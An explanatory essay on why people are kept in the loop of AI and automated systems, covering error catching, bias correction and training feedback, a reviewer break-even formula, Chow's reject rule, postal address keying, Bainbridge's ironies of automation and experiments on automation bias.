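# Why people stay in the loop of AI systems: catching errors, correcting bias and improving training data

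## The three roles, and when a human check helps

An AI system has a human in the loop when a person supplies labels, reviews outputs or makes the final decision. A label is the answer a person attaches to an example so that a model can learn from it, such as "cat" on a photograph or "repaid" on an old loan. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the usual reason for involving a person, which is to combine the strengths of people and machines. The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

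The usual argument for keeping a person in the loop is that they can do three jobs. Error catching means finding and fixing outputs that are factually wrong, or wrong for the particular case. Bias correction means changing outputs that treat groups unfairly, even if those outputs fit the model's training data. Data feedback means supplying the labels, ratings and corrections that developers use to train or retrain a model. Each job seems to require the person to see something the machine has missed, and this becomes harder to assume as machines improve.

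### One loan application

Suppose a bank uses a model to recommend whether to approve applications for personal loans. A loan officer is the reviewer, the person who checks the model's output and can change it. If she decides against the recommendation, her decision is an override. A woman who earns 4,200 a month applies, but the software that reads her payslip swaps two digits and passes 2,400 to the model, which recommends refusal. The officer opens the payslip, sees the real figure and approves the loan. This is a simple case of error catching because the correct answer was in the file.

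Now suppose the income figure is correct but low, because the applicant spent half of last year on parental leave and has since gone back to full pay. A refusal would be sound for most people with that income, but it is a mistake for her. In *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article on how to regulate such systems, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call this kind of fix situational correction. In their example, a program estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion, but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse one. They list situational correction separately from error correction, but it can also be counted as error catching, since in both cases the output was wrong for this person and the reviewer had the information to see it. They add that tailoring is easy to take too far. Everyone's circumstances are unusual in some way, and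 a reviewer who departs from the recommendation every time loses the benefit of treating like cases alike.

Some months later, the officer notices that the model refuses applicants from one immigrant community far more often than other applicants with similar finances. No single file contains a mistake. The model learned from the bank's old decisions, in which earlier officers turned that community away, so its refusals fit its data. She begins to correct the bias by approving applicants from the community whom the model would refuse.

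An officer can catch a misread payslip in a single file, but a skewed refusal rate shows up only across hundreds, so an officer who sees a few files a day may never spot it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight that draws on computer science, psychology and law, likewise distinguishes real-time oversight, where someone overrides single outputs, from slower kinds that use data gathered over days or weeks. It gives monitoring group fairness as an example of the slower work.

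Meanwhile, the bank has logged every override. At the end of the year, its engineers use the officer's corrections as data feedback by adding the corrected cases to the training data and retraining both the payslip reader and the scoring model. If all goes well, the reader swaps fewer digits and the model rejects fewer people from the community.

### Checking a decision and teaching a model

The officer helped train the system without any extra work, because the click that overrode the machine also produced a label. Checking and teaching are still different jobs. To check a decision, she has to act before it takes effect, and if her attention lapses, one applicant suffers. She can take until the end of the year to provide labels, but any mistake she makes consistently will carry over into decisions about people whose files she never opens. Many people who teach a system never check its decisions.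 An annotator who tags photographs for a living, for example, has no say in what the finished system does.

Software engineers make much the same distinction. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023) describes ten standard designs for developers: four for training, four for operation and two for cooperation between person and model. In active learning, a training design, the model selects the unlabelled examples likely to improve it most, and a person labels them. In "thumbs up or down", an operating design, someone using the finished system corrects a wrong output with a button. Continuous learning combines the two activities by regularly retraining the model on examples that people label during use, as the bank did. Andersen and Maalej give the limited reliability of prediction models as a main reason for involving people.

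Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, focus more on who makes the final decision. They reserve "human in the loop" for systems where the AI decides and people guide it, such as a video recommender that takes corrections. Where a person decides and the AI assists, they prefer "AI in the loop". In their example, a physician prescribes steroids for a diabetic patient's knee pain, gets a warning from the program, and then makes her own decision. By their definitions, the loan officer works with an AI in the loop when deciding on a loan and becomes a human in the loop when the engineers retrain the model. Most people use "human in the loop" for both, but the distinction affects what to measure. Testing the model's accuracy may be enough when the model decides, but when the officer decides, evaluators need to measure how well the officer and the model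 perform together.

### Where the account comes from

The three jobs appear to have no single founding text. Different literatures supply different parts of the list.

The legal part is the most careful. Crootof and colleagues name nine reasons why a policymaker might want a human in the loop. The first is corrective and covers error, situational and bias correction. The other eight are resilience (a backup if the system fails), justification of decisions, the dignity of the people affected, accountability, proof that somebody has done something, friction to slow the process down, "warm body" roles that preserve jobs, and an interface between the system and its users. None of these eight requires the person to be more accurate than the machine, and they point out that a regulator may want a human there even if performance suffers somewhat.

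Teaching is missing from their nine because they define a human in the loop as someone involved in "a single, particular decision", which leaves out the annotator. They chose this narrow definition because lawmakers tend to think that way, but they call it misleading, since people also choose the training data and design the system. The machine-learning literature starts with people as a source of data. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning*, describe the field's aim as an accurate prediction model at minimum cost, and much of their survey covers which examples to label and how to get the labels cheaply.

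Popular explainers group three roles together, though even they differ on which three. IBM's *What is human-in-the-loop?* describes people fixing errors, catching biased outputs and giving feedback that models use to adapt, but concedes that human intelligence can be quite biased too. Lasky's (2025) encyclopedia entry, *Human-in-the-loop (HITL)*, also gives people three jobs, but lists them as labelling data, tuning the model and validating its outputs, with no mention of bias.

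### The break-even condition

Crootof and colleagues warn policymakers against assuming that combining a machine with a person gives the best of both. For error catching, simple algebra shows when the combination does.

Let a be the machine's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right before anyone looks at them. When an output is wrong, the reviewer fixes it with probability d. When an output is right, the reviewer spoils it with probability f, for instance by "correcting" an income figure that had nothing wrong with it. After the review, the right outputs are the ones that were right and survived, plus the ones that were wrong and got fixed:

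final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

Subtract a to get the change that the review makes:

change = (1 − a)d − af

The first term is what the reviewer repairs and the second is what she damages. Review raises accuracy only if the first is larger, which is to say if

d/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. It is 4 at 80% accuracy and 49 at 98%. So a reviewer of a 98% accurate machine has to be more than 49 times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one for her changes to improve accuracy.

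To see how this plays out, give the officer some invented but not outlandish abilities. She fixes half of the wrong outputs (d = 0.5) and spoils one right output in twenty (f = 0.05), so d/f is 10. For every 1,000 applications:

| Machine alone | Wrong outputs fixed | Right outputs spoiled | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 40 | 86% |
| 90.9% | about 45 | about 45 | 90.9% |
| 95% | 25 | 47.5 | 92.75% |
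| 98% | 10 | 49 | 94.1% |

The break-even point is a machine accuracy of about 91%. The officer is equally good in the top and bottom rows, but in the bottom row the machine is 98% accurate, so she has only 20 errors to find and 980 right answers she could spoil. If she still catches half the errors, she lowers accuracy if she spoils more than about one right answer in a hundred. Even if she caught every error, she would lower accuracy by spoiling much more than two in a hundred.

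In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) derives the same condition for a reviewer that is a language model answering again after receiving further information. In one experiment, the model Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems alone and got 83.8% right. It then solved them again after seeing worked solutions from another model, Mistral. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but got 114 of its 419 right ones wrong, and its accuracy fell to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral started at 34.6%, corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers, got 10 of its 173 right ones wrong and finished at 85.2%. Reitich stresses that such rates are specific to a task and set-up and are not fixed properties of a model. The same is surely true of human reviewers' rates.

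Researchers who study people use other terms for these quantities. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure them, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice (1 − d) and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice (f). These matches are approximate because someone can reject a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one.

One experiment suggests that f can be much larger than one in twenty. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to tell truthful statements from deceptive ones with the help of a model that was about 90% accurate, and they were right 76% of the time. These figures are not enough to calculate d and f separately, but participants must have overturned at least about 16% of the model's correct judgments, and more if they fixed any of its errors. People are notoriously bad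 at detecting lies, so this is a hard test for a reviewer.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) used a more everyday task, asking 240 people online to judge used-car prices with an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time. The AI gave three right answers for every wrong one, so by the formula d/f must be more than 3 for the human check to improve accuracy. A participant who spoiled a fifth of the correct advice would have to fix more than three-fifths of the wrong advice. A trained loan officer with access to the payslip might manage that easily, but someone would have to measure it.

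### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats all errors as equally serious, but they rarely are. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that looks for cancer in photographs of skin, where a missed cancer and a false alarm differ in seriousness. If a missed error does harm L and a spoiled right answer does harm M, review reduces the total harm when (1 − a)dL > afM. With the officer's abilities and a 98% accurate machine, that happens once a missed error is more than 4.9 times as harmful as a spoiled right answer. A bank might well think a bad loan is that much worse than turning away a good customer, but an applicant wrongly refused would probably set the figures differently. The officer's salary is a further cost.

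The values of d and f also change as the machine improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of how much AI output people can safely verify, notes that better accuracy makes the remaining errors rarer, and that human inspectors are especially prone to miss rare targets. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice or its failure to raise an alert despite other evidence, has the same effect on d. Oversight also depends on what *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) calls epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the system and the consequences of stepping in. An officer who sees only a score has very little of it.

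But f may fall along with d. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants that the AI's reading of the car's photographs agreed with its reading of the specifications. Those participants followed the advice more often whether or not it was correct, although the AI was no more accurate when the two readings agreed. By the formula, this blind deference can raise accuracy. A reviewer who approves everything has d and f both at zero. She corrects none of the machine's errors, but if the machine is 98% accurate, her final accuracy is also 98%, well above the conscientious officer's 94.1%.

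It may be better to send the officer fewer files. In a design Andersen and Maalej call active moderation, people judge only the cases where the model is unsure. The relevant value of a is then the machine's accuracy on those cases alone. Suppose the 98% accurate model flags 50 applications in every 1,000 as doubtful, and 15 of the 50 are wrong. The officer fixes 7 or 8 of them and wrongly changes about 2 of the 35 correct ones, so overall accuracy rises to nearly 98.6%. The model's other 5 errors, which it was confident about, are not reviewed and remain uncorrected.

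Wrong overrides also make bad training data. By the same sums, half of the overrides that change the outcome are mistakes at the break-even point. With the 98% accurate machine and no sorting of files, the officer makes 59 such overrides per 1,000 applications, and 49 of them (about 83%) are wrong. If the bank's engineers use that log in the next round of training without checking it, most of the officer's corrections will teach the model something false.

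Bias correction fits the formula least well, because a and f both depend on a standard of what is right. The payslip is enough to establish the woman's income, but nothing in the file establishes whether the officer was right to approve an applicant whom the model refused because of the bank's past decisions. If the standard is agreement with those decisions, the officer made a correct output wrong, but if it is equal treatment, she corrected a wrong one.

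## 1950s to 1990s: people as the backup for unreliable machines

Early machines made so many mistakes that engineers seldom had to ask whether a person could do better. For example, Munson, Duda and Hart (1968) reported in *Experiments with Highleyman's Data* that general statistical methods misread 42 to 60% of the hand-printed characters in one test collection. They reduced the error rate to 32% by having a program pick out the edges of each character first. They also estimated the lowest error rate people could reach and suggested it as a standard for machines.

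At a 32% error rate, a reviewer breaks even if they are a little more than twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, which most people who can read would manage easily. Deciding how to divide the work between people and machines was harder. Researchers proposed dividing it by type of task, degree of control, and individual case.

### Fitts's list and the levels of automation

Paul Fitts, an American psychologist, edited a 1951 report on air traffic control called *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. It contains a short list of what people and the machines of the time each did better:

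| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
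| Exercising judgement | |

Engineers used the list as a design method, giving each task to whichever side did it better. For example, a clerk should read a badly written address, since that takes pattern perception and judgement, and a machine should sort the envelopes. Such lists later got the nickname MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Every entry compares people with the technology of 1951, so the method gives people a task only until machines can do it as well. Several entries in the left-hand column look doubtful today.

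A person and a computer can also share a single task. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater vehicles with mechanical arms that an operator controls from a distance. No robot of the time could do an unfamiliar job on the seabed alone, so the practical question was how much of the job to give the computer. Their scale of automation has ten levels. At level 1, the person does all the deciding and the computer at most carries out the result. Some of the higher levels are easier to picture in the loan office:

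| Level | What the computer does | In the loan office |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Suggests an action, which the person need not follow | The software recommends refusal and the officer decides |
| 5 | Chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves | The refusal goes out once the officer clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Chooses an action and tells the person in time to stop it | The refusal goes out at five o'clock unless the officer stops it |
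| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports it afterwards | The officer gets a list of the day's refusals |
| 10 | Does the job if it judges that it should, and reports it only if it judges that the person should know | The officer may never hear of the refusal |

An officer who reads every file will get the same results from levels 5 and 6. If she is off sick, however, no refusals go out at level 5, but all of them go out at level 6, including the one with the misread payslip. From level 7 upwards, she can only repair mistakes after they have taken effect. The scale is useful for describing a design, but it doesn't show which level suits a machine of a given accuracy.

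### Chow's rule

A designer may not want the same level for every case. Sending only the doubtful cases to a person, as in active moderation, requires a hand-over rule to decide which cases those are. C. K. Chow of Burroughs, a business-machine company, found the best such rule under simple assumptions.

In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) considered a machine that reads numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. Worn print and electrical noise prevent the signals from matching stored patterns exactly, so the machine has to work out which character most probably produced each signal. Chow added a "reject" output for characters too ambiguous to name. Agrawala reprinted the paper in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), whose preface lists character reading as one of only three uses of pattern recognition to have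 reached the market.

The rule follows from comparing two expected costs. Let p be the probability that the machine's best answer is right. A correct answer costs c, an error costs e and a hand-over costs h, with c the smallest and e the largest. If the machine answers, the expected cost is

pc + (1 − p)e

If it hands the case over, the cost is h. Answering is at least as cheap when

p ≥ (e − h)/(e − c)

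The usual way to write this is p ≥ 1 − t, where

t = (h − c)/(e − c)

So t is the highest chance of error at which the machine may still answer. Suppose an error has a penalty of 10, a hand-over has a penalty of 1 and a correct answer has none. Then t is 0.1, and every case below 90% confidence goes to a person. At 95% confidence, answering has an expected penalty of 0.5, which is lower than the penalty for handing over. At 80%, the expected penalty is 2, so the machine should hand over. If an error had a penalty of 100, the machine would need to be 99% confident to answer.

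This version treats all errors as equally bad. Chow's general version gives each kind of misreading its own weight. Reading a four as an asterisk, for example, may be less serious than reading it as a nine, because an asterisk in the middle of an amount is easier to notice than a wrong digit.

#### Errors against hand-overs

A stricter threshold leaves fewer errors but creates more work for people. To see how the exchange goes, take 1,000 invented images of addresses. The machine is 99% confident of its reading for 700 of them, 96% for 150, 80% for 100 and 40% for the last 50. Suppose these confidences are accurate, and keep the costs of 10 for an error and 1 for a hand-over:

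| Hand over below | Images handed over | Machine errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 63 | 630 |
| 50% | 50 | 33 | 380 |
| 90% | 150 | 13 | 280 |
| 98% | 300 | 7 | 370 |
| Always | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The first 50 hand-overs prevent 30 errors, the next 100 prevent 20, and the next 150 prevent only 6. The 90% threshold costs the least, as the formula predicts. Chow also proved that no other way of choosing the same number of hand-overs leaves fewer errors on average.

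Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the whole curve that links the two rates. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates that the slope of this curve at any point equals the threshold t, because the last case handed over has probability t of being wrong. At t = 0.1, ten more hand-overs prevent about one error, and at t = 0.01 it takes a hundred. A manager can use this to decide whether another clerk is worth the wages.

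The 1970 paper also shows that the error rate can be calculated from the hand-over rates at different thresholds. If the machine's probabilities are right, its owner therefore needs no answer key to learn how many mistakes it makes.

#### Trustworthy probabilities

That proviso is the rule's main weakness. Suppose the machine reports 95% confidence on the 100 images where it is actually right 80% of the time. It will keep them all, and the total cost will rise from 280 to 380. The reported probabilities imply 5 errors in that group when there are 20, so the machine's owner won't notice the problem from them. The clerks won't notice it either, because they never see those images.

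*Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer and reported better results with this method on remote-sensing images. The problem still affects modern systems. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that good probabilities are especially hard to get from deep neural networks.

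To apply the rule, the machine needs to know only which side of the threshold a case falls on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes. If the threshold is 80%, a true probability of 88% leads to the same decision as one of 96%. A badly calibrated machine can therefore still hand over the right cases if it ranks cases well and someone sets the threshold by checking a sample. Researchers still build on the rule, and *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) takes it as the definition of optimal rejection.

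Chow's formula also uses a single number for the cost of a hand-over, which has to cover the person's mistakes as well as her wages. Say her time costs 0.5 per image, she misreads 5% of the images she gets, and each error costs 10. Her mistakes then add 0.5 per image, so a hand-over costs 1 and the threshold is 90%. If she misreads 15%, a hand-over costs 2 and the threshold drops to 80%, because a less reliable person should get fewer cases. The rule doesn't account for which cases she is bad at. Researchers took up that problem much later with learned hand-over rules.

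### Reading the post

The United States Postal Service (USPS) ran a very large system on this logic. Its sorting machines photographed each envelope and tried to read the address. If they failed, they sent the image to a remote encoding centre, where a worker called a keyer typed what was missing. A sorting machine then applied the result to the envelope as a barcode. USPS's *2001 Comprehensive Statement on Postal Operations* (2001) says that an image went to a centre once "all electronic means of resolving address information have been exhausted". It gives no confidence threshold, so it is unclear whether the engineers used Chow's formula, but they divided the cases as he had proposed.

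Keyers often saw the machine's partial reading along with the image, so they could complete an address in a few keystrokes. Many images took them little more than a second, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016). A supervisor interviewed for USPS's *On the Job* put their pace at about 7,150 keystrokes an hour.

The first centre opened in Salt Lake City in 1994, and USPS had 55 of them within three years. In the 1990s, as USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024) recalls, the machines could read fewer than half of the addresses they processed. By 2024 they could read about 99%. The human side of the work shrank accordingly:

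| Year | Centres | Images sent to keyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 55 | 19 billion in the year, or about 52 million a day |
| End of 2001 | 25 | |
| 2002 | 20 | |
| 2015 | 1 | 2 billion in the year, or about 5.5 million a day |
| 2021 | 1 | 4.7 million a day |
| 2024 | 1 | 2.3 million a day |

The centre counts and the 2024 volume are official. The yearly volumes come from the Tribune, and the 2021 figure comes from NALC, the letter carriers' union. By these numbers, the daily volume fell by about 96% between 1997 and 2024. The last centre had more than 1,600 employees in 2015 and just over 730 in 2024.

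Better machines explain most of this decline, though people also send fewer handwritten letters. USPS attributed the 30 closures between September 1999 and the end of 2001 to improved recognition, and its *Postal Operations* gives the same reason for five more in 2002. When the Wichita centre closed in 2013, its manager said that USPS had created such centres knowing that new technology would eventually make them unnecessary. In this case, at least, people were needed because the machines were worse at the job, and fewer were needed as the machines improved.

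The Salt Lake City centre was supposed to run for ten years, but it celebrated its thirtieth anniversary in 2024. As other centres closed, it took over their more difficult work, including change-of-address mail. It also handles parcels, and in 2016 computers could read only about 80% of those, compared with 99% of letters. When machines become good at one task, people may move to another that machines still do poorly. The keyers have also tagged some images for AI, which makes them a source of training data.

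The record contains less evidence about error catching in the strict sense. Keyers handle only the addresses that the machine has flagged as unreadable, so they never see the ones it misread with confidence. The USPS figure of 99% "readable" addresses therefore doesn't mean that the machines read 99% correctly. To find the confident mistakes, someone would have to check the mail that the machines had passed, nearly all of which is fine.

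### Bainbridge's ironies

Keyers spent their whole shift on hard cases, but automation was creating a different kind of job in power stations, chemical plants and cockpits. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". That year Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why such a job might be impossible to do well.

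Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) begins with a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and should be removed from the system. The designer automates whatever he can and leaves the operator the tasks he could not work out how to automate, which may have little in common except their difficulty. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

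Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and overcorrects, so the output swings around the target. After some years of watching a machine do the work, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. She will also find it hard to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from her own control. Because she takes over only when something has gone wrong, she needs above-average skill at that moment.

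Her knowledge of the plant also fades. People easily recall what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation could not be expected to have.

Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person called in by an alarm doesn't have that time, and has to act on very little information if the fault develops quickly.

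Even an operator who only has to watch the machine and call for help may miss a fault. Bainbridge cited laboratory research on vigilance, going back to Mackworth in 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can detect faults instead, but someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a written log doesn't ensure attention either, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

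Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the person monitoring the computer "has been given an impossible task". The designers installed the computer because it could do the job better than a person, and then asked a person to confirm that it was doing the job properly. If it takes more factors into account and works faster than the operator can, the operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor for the task in the first place, it is hard to see why the operator's judgement should prevail when the operator disagrees with the computer.

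Under the break-even condition, a reviewer can improve on a machine that is more accurate than she is, so "impossible" is too strong if taken literally. A person who could never run the plant alone might still recognise a reading that makes no physical sense, just as the loan officer can read a payslip without being able to compute a credit score. Bainbridge's argument does show that this ability is hard to keep as the machine improves, because the operator gets less practice.

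The paper is about five pages long and reports no experiment of its own. Laboratory studies support its claim about vigilance, but its worry about the next generation of operators was a forecast. Much of the argument also concerns time pressure, and Bainbridge thought that people working without it could be "impressive problem solvers". She made another exception for plants with frequent alarms, where operators get plenty of practice at controlling the process and thinking about it. Postal keyers were in roughly that position. They dealt with failures all day, the machine showed them where the failures were, and a slow answer only delayed a letter. Most controlled experiments on how people monitor automation came in the following decades.

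#### Remedies and their costs

Bainbridge offered several remedies, most of them expensive. A process that is simple and cheap to stop should shut down automatically, but an aircraft in flight cannot do that. For faults that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

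Operators could keep their manual skills by running the process by hand briefly each shift, or by practising on a simulator. A simulator can show them rare faults that the trainer knows about, but not faults that nobody has foreseen, so training also has to teach general problem-solving strategies. Bainbridge thought it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence when the instructions don't cover a problem. The most successful automatic systems, which rarely need help, may therefore require the most spending on training.

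Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to watch for unusual movements and to fail obviously, because automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. She advised against adding artificial computer failures to keep bored operators alert, since they would stop trusting the computer. In a study by Ephrath that she cites, performance got worse with computer assistance because the operators made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer's output as well.

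### The objection to lists of strengths

Bainbridge had already reported that several writers no longer thought Fitts's approach sufficient. Assigning each task to the person or the machine, whichever does it better, ignores how the two will work together and how the person will stay skilled and motivated. Which one does better may also depend on the setting. Bainbridge cites work by Ephrath and Young in which manual control gave better results when there was one thing to control, but an autopilot gave better results in a busy cockpit simulator.

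In the 2002 paper *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Sidney Dekker and David Woods, two researchers on human error and system safety, made the most direct attack on the assumption that people and machines have fixed strengths and weaknesses. Under that assumption, a designer can replace a human weakness with a machine strength without changing anything else. In their view, automation changes the work itself. It creates new tasks, such as setting up the machine and working out what it is doing, and people adapt their habits to it. The human strengths the designer counted on may no longer exist once the system is running. Dekker and Woods extended the criticism to schemes that divide work by level of automation, because these also treat the problem as deciding how much people and machines should each do.

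Fitts's list includes improvisation and judgement among human strengths, so a designer who follows it will automate the routine running of a plant and leave operators to monitor it and handle emergencies. But operators developed that judgement by running the plant every day, which the new design no longer lets them do. In the same way, a loan officer who only approves recommendations instead of assessing applications herself could get worse at spotting an odd payslip, even though she has more time to look.

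*The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes a related criticism of how designers manage people. They usually treat variation in human performance as a liability, to be removed or controlled through training, procedures and automation. The paper argues that few of these tools would work at all if people did not adapt them to circumstances. On this view, a designer who leaves operators no room to vary what they do removes much of the reason for having them there.

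The postal system is a partial counterexample. For decades, USPS machines read the addresses they could and people keyed in the rest. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Each address was a separate problem, the machine flagged the addresses it could not read, and keyers did not need to know what it had done with the previous envelope. A power station has none of these advantages, because the operator must take over from whatever state the automatic system has left the plant in.

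Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and machines could "get along together" instead of who should do what. They argued that a good machine partner lets people see what it is doing and is easy to redirect. Bainbridge had pointed out 19 years earlier that if an operator has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if that rules out a faster or better method.

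## 1990s and 2000s: how well people caught machine errors in cockpits and clinics

Bainbridge drew on vigilance research and on how control rooms worked to argue against relying on people to monitor automatic systems. In the early 1990s, psychologists began to test her argument directly by building automatic systems that failed on a schedule and counting how many failures people caught.

The main worry was pilots. NASA's system for reporting aviation incidents already had a category for "complacency", meaning that a crew stopped keeping watch because they wrongly assumed all was well. But it is hard to tell from an incident report whether a crew missed something because they were complacent or just busy.

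### Watching gauges in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which a total of 40 people spent four half-hour sessions at a flight simulation on a desktop computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 adults.

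Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand while a computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer drifted out of range. Usually the computer detected this, lit a red warning and fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had about ten seconds to spot the fault and press a key. All the participants knew that the computer was not completely reliable.

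For half of the participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant, at either 14 of every 16 faults caught (87.5%) or 9 of every 16 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. The people with the changeable computer were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those with the steady computer caught only about a third. Both groups had done well when they watched the gauges without help. The people with the steady computer did no better at the joystick or fuel tanks to make up for the faults they missed.

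The computer caught 72% of the faults on average in both conditions. A person who catches a third of the rest raises the total to about 81%, while one who catches 82% of the rest raises it to about 95%. The two groups had the same average machine accuracy but very different values of d, the chance of fixing a wrong output in the break-even condition.

In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring. The steady group improved but still did worse than the other group.

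People's watchfulness didn't differ significantly whether the steady computer caught 56% or 87.5% of the faults. The experiment therefore shows that a consistent machine makes people less watchful, but not that a more accurate one does. Parasuraman and colleagues explained this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. They expected complacency to be a problem at 99% reliability too, but didn't test it.

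The other tasks also mattered. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people who had only the gauges to watch caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. A loan officer who only checks payslips may likewise do much better than one who also answers the phone.

"Complacency" may be the wrong word here, because someone with three jobs and a computer that handles one of them has good reason to look at that one less often. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), arguing that even a person who checks an instrument as often as they should will miss some failures. They concluded that researchers need to know how often people ought to look before they can call anyone complacent. A missed fault still goes uncorrected, even if the person who missed it is less to blame.

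The 1992 report also describes an experiment on returning to manual control. Participants worked by hand for ten minutes, had one task automated for ten minutes, and then took it back. Automating one task helped with some of the others, though the benefit faded with practice. Returning to manual work caused no significant loss. This is mildly reassuring about short breaks, but ten minutes is far too short to test Bainbridge's worry that skills fade over years.

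### Omission and commission errors

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, two American psychologists, counted two kinds of error as automation bias. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the machine did not report it, and a commission error by acting on a wrong instruction or announcement from the machine. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, still uses these terms.

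Suppose the bank's software flags payslips that are hard to read. If it misreads one without flagging it and the officer doesn't open the document, she makes an omission error. If it recommends refusal and she refuses, even though the payslip on her desk shows sufficient income, she makes a commission error. More careful checking would prevent the omission error, but she makes the commission error by giving too little weight to evidence she already has.

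Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how people respond when a computer misses an event or recommends the wrong action in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, half of them with a very reliable computer that reported events and recommended what to do. When the computer failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When it recommended the wrong action, the students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them that the gauges were always right.

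So d was 0.59 for silent failures and about 0.35 for bad advice. The comparison with the unaided students shows that the events were easy to notice, so most of the misses came from having the computer.

Professional pilots made such errors too. *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports that 25 airline pilots in a simulator missed about 55% of the events that the automation failed to report. Later sources disagree about the rate of commission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of this research, gives 100%, because all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), a doctoral thesis, gives 0% for what seems to be the same study. The omission rate is better evidence because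 it comes from several events rather than one.

### Rare errors

A better machine also makes fewer errors, and their rarity can make them easier to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for a tool among overlapping everyday objects, a task modelled on checking luggage by X-ray. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, volunteers gave up sooner on each image.

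If a wrong output from a machine were as hard to spot as one of these tools, the break-even condition would give the following limits on how many right outputs a reviewer may spoil:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Chance of fixing a wrong one (d) | Right outputs she may spoil before review does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.93 | 93% |
| 10% | 0.84 | 9.3% |
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.7% |

Most of the fall in the last column comes from the growing number of correct outputs. If d had stayed at 0.93, the limit in the bottom row would be 0.94%, so the rarity effect lowers it by a further quarter.

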